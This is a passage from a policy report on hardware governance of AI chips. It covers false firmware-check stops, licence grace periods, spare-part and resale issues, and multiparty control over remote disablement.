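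Refusing power is the strongest response and the easiest for a host board to enforce. It is also the most disruptive, because the server cannot do any work or run its own diagnostics. A better response would keep the AI chips off but still provide a repair mode. Argus does something similar when it does not recognise the host board, still offering a remote console and firmware updates.

### False stops

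An automatic stop can affect honest owners. In an April 2025 notice, HPE reported that some Gen11 servers stopped while restarting during a firmware update, with a message that SPDM authentication had failed. iLO also stopped responding. The customers were installing HPE's own update package, and the fault was in HPE's firmware. The workaround was to restart the server by hand, reset iLO and run the update again. HPE added a permanent fix to the notice in May.

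An earlier notice, from HPE (2023), describes Gen11 servers that occasionally failed the same check during repeated restarts, as in a stress test. HPE added a fix to that notice in February 2025, almost two years later. Neither notice gives the number of servers affected. HPE's documentation for iLO 6 applies these checks to expansion cards and drives, not to the management card, but a check on the management card could fail for similar reasons.

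If an operator has *N* servers, each server runs the check *r* times a year, and an honest server fails with probability *q*, the expected number of false stops is

*N* × *r* × *q*

If 10,000 servers were each checked at a monthly restart, and one check in 10,000 wrongly failed, there would be 12 false stops a year. Hourly checks with the same failure rate would cause 8,760. Frequent checks should therefore require several failures in a row before stopping a server.

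This average also hides the danger of a bad update, which can make thousands of servers fail on the same day. Repeating the check would not help if every attempt failed for the same reason. Operators would have to install updates in stages, and the verifier would have to give them time to correct a fault.

Licences can provide that time. If a licence lasts *P* days and the chip normally renews it every *R* days, an honest operator has at least *P* − *R* days to fix an interruption, while an evader gets at most *P* days. A seven-day licence with daily renewal gives the honest operator at least six days.

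The response should also depend on what failed. A missing answer may come from a broken cable, so an alert and a few days' grace are reasonable. A valid signature over unapproved firmware is much stronger evidence of a problem, although the operator may have installed a new release before the regulator added it to the approved list. Reducing performance until someone has checked would be sensible. Refusing power is easier to justify if the operator then cannot explain the firmware or keeps using it.

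### Spare parts and resale

Locking one hardware part to another can make repairs expensive. According to Wccftech, AMD's boot check ties a processor to a manufacturer's signing key rather than to one motherboard because a failed $600 board could otherwise make $10,000 of processors useless. A governance check that accepted only one card for each host board would likewise make a working board useless when its card failed, unless someone could approve a replacement quickly.

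Resale is harder because, as ServeTheHome warns, nobody can tell by looking at a used AMD processor whether its fuses tie it to a particular maker. The site's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* suggests a permanent release, after which a processor could never use the boot check again but would work in any system with the check turned off. This would reduce waste, but on governed hardware it would also give the operator a legal-looking way to remove the controls. A governed part should instead stay governed after resale, with the regulator transferring its registration to the new owner.

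### Who should hold the veto

A party that can refuse a licence can stop someone else's data centre. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, because many countries would not accept one government having so much power over their computers. Whoever holds this power could also misuse it in a trade dispute unrelated to AI rules, and a thief who stole control of the system could disrupt many companies at once.

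Several parties could share the decision. If any *m* of *n* parties can approve a licence, then *n* − *m* + 1 parties acting together can block it. With five parties and a threshold of three, it takes three to approve and three to block. If all five had to agree, any one of them could stop the chips. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of multiparty approval for AI training, and that its designers would have to decide what happens when a party does not respond.

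If the parties fail to act, chips that need regular licences stop, while chips that the parties must agree on a command to disable keep running. Requiring a disable command is safer for honest operators, but an evader could try to block the command from reaching the chip.

### Who should approve a replacement card

The operator should not be able to approve a replacement alone, but a committee of governments would be too slow for a routine repair. Petrie and Aarne let different kinds of update require approval from different parties, and the same principle would work for cards. The server maker could approve an ordinary replacement and report it to the regulator. Adding firmware to the approved list would require approval from both the server maker and the regulator, and changing who has the right to approve would require approval from every party.

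Operators also need spare cards on site, because a server full of AI chips is expensive to leave idle. The maker could register a few spares for each data centre in advance. If 2% of cards failed each year, an operator with 1,000 servers would need about 20 replacements a year, so five registered spares would last about three months. A technician could fit one immediately under a temporary approval lasting, say, 14 days. The maker would grant permanent approval once it received the old card or an inspector confirmed that the card had been destroyed. If neither happened in time, the AI chips would run at reduced performance until the operator accounted for the old card.
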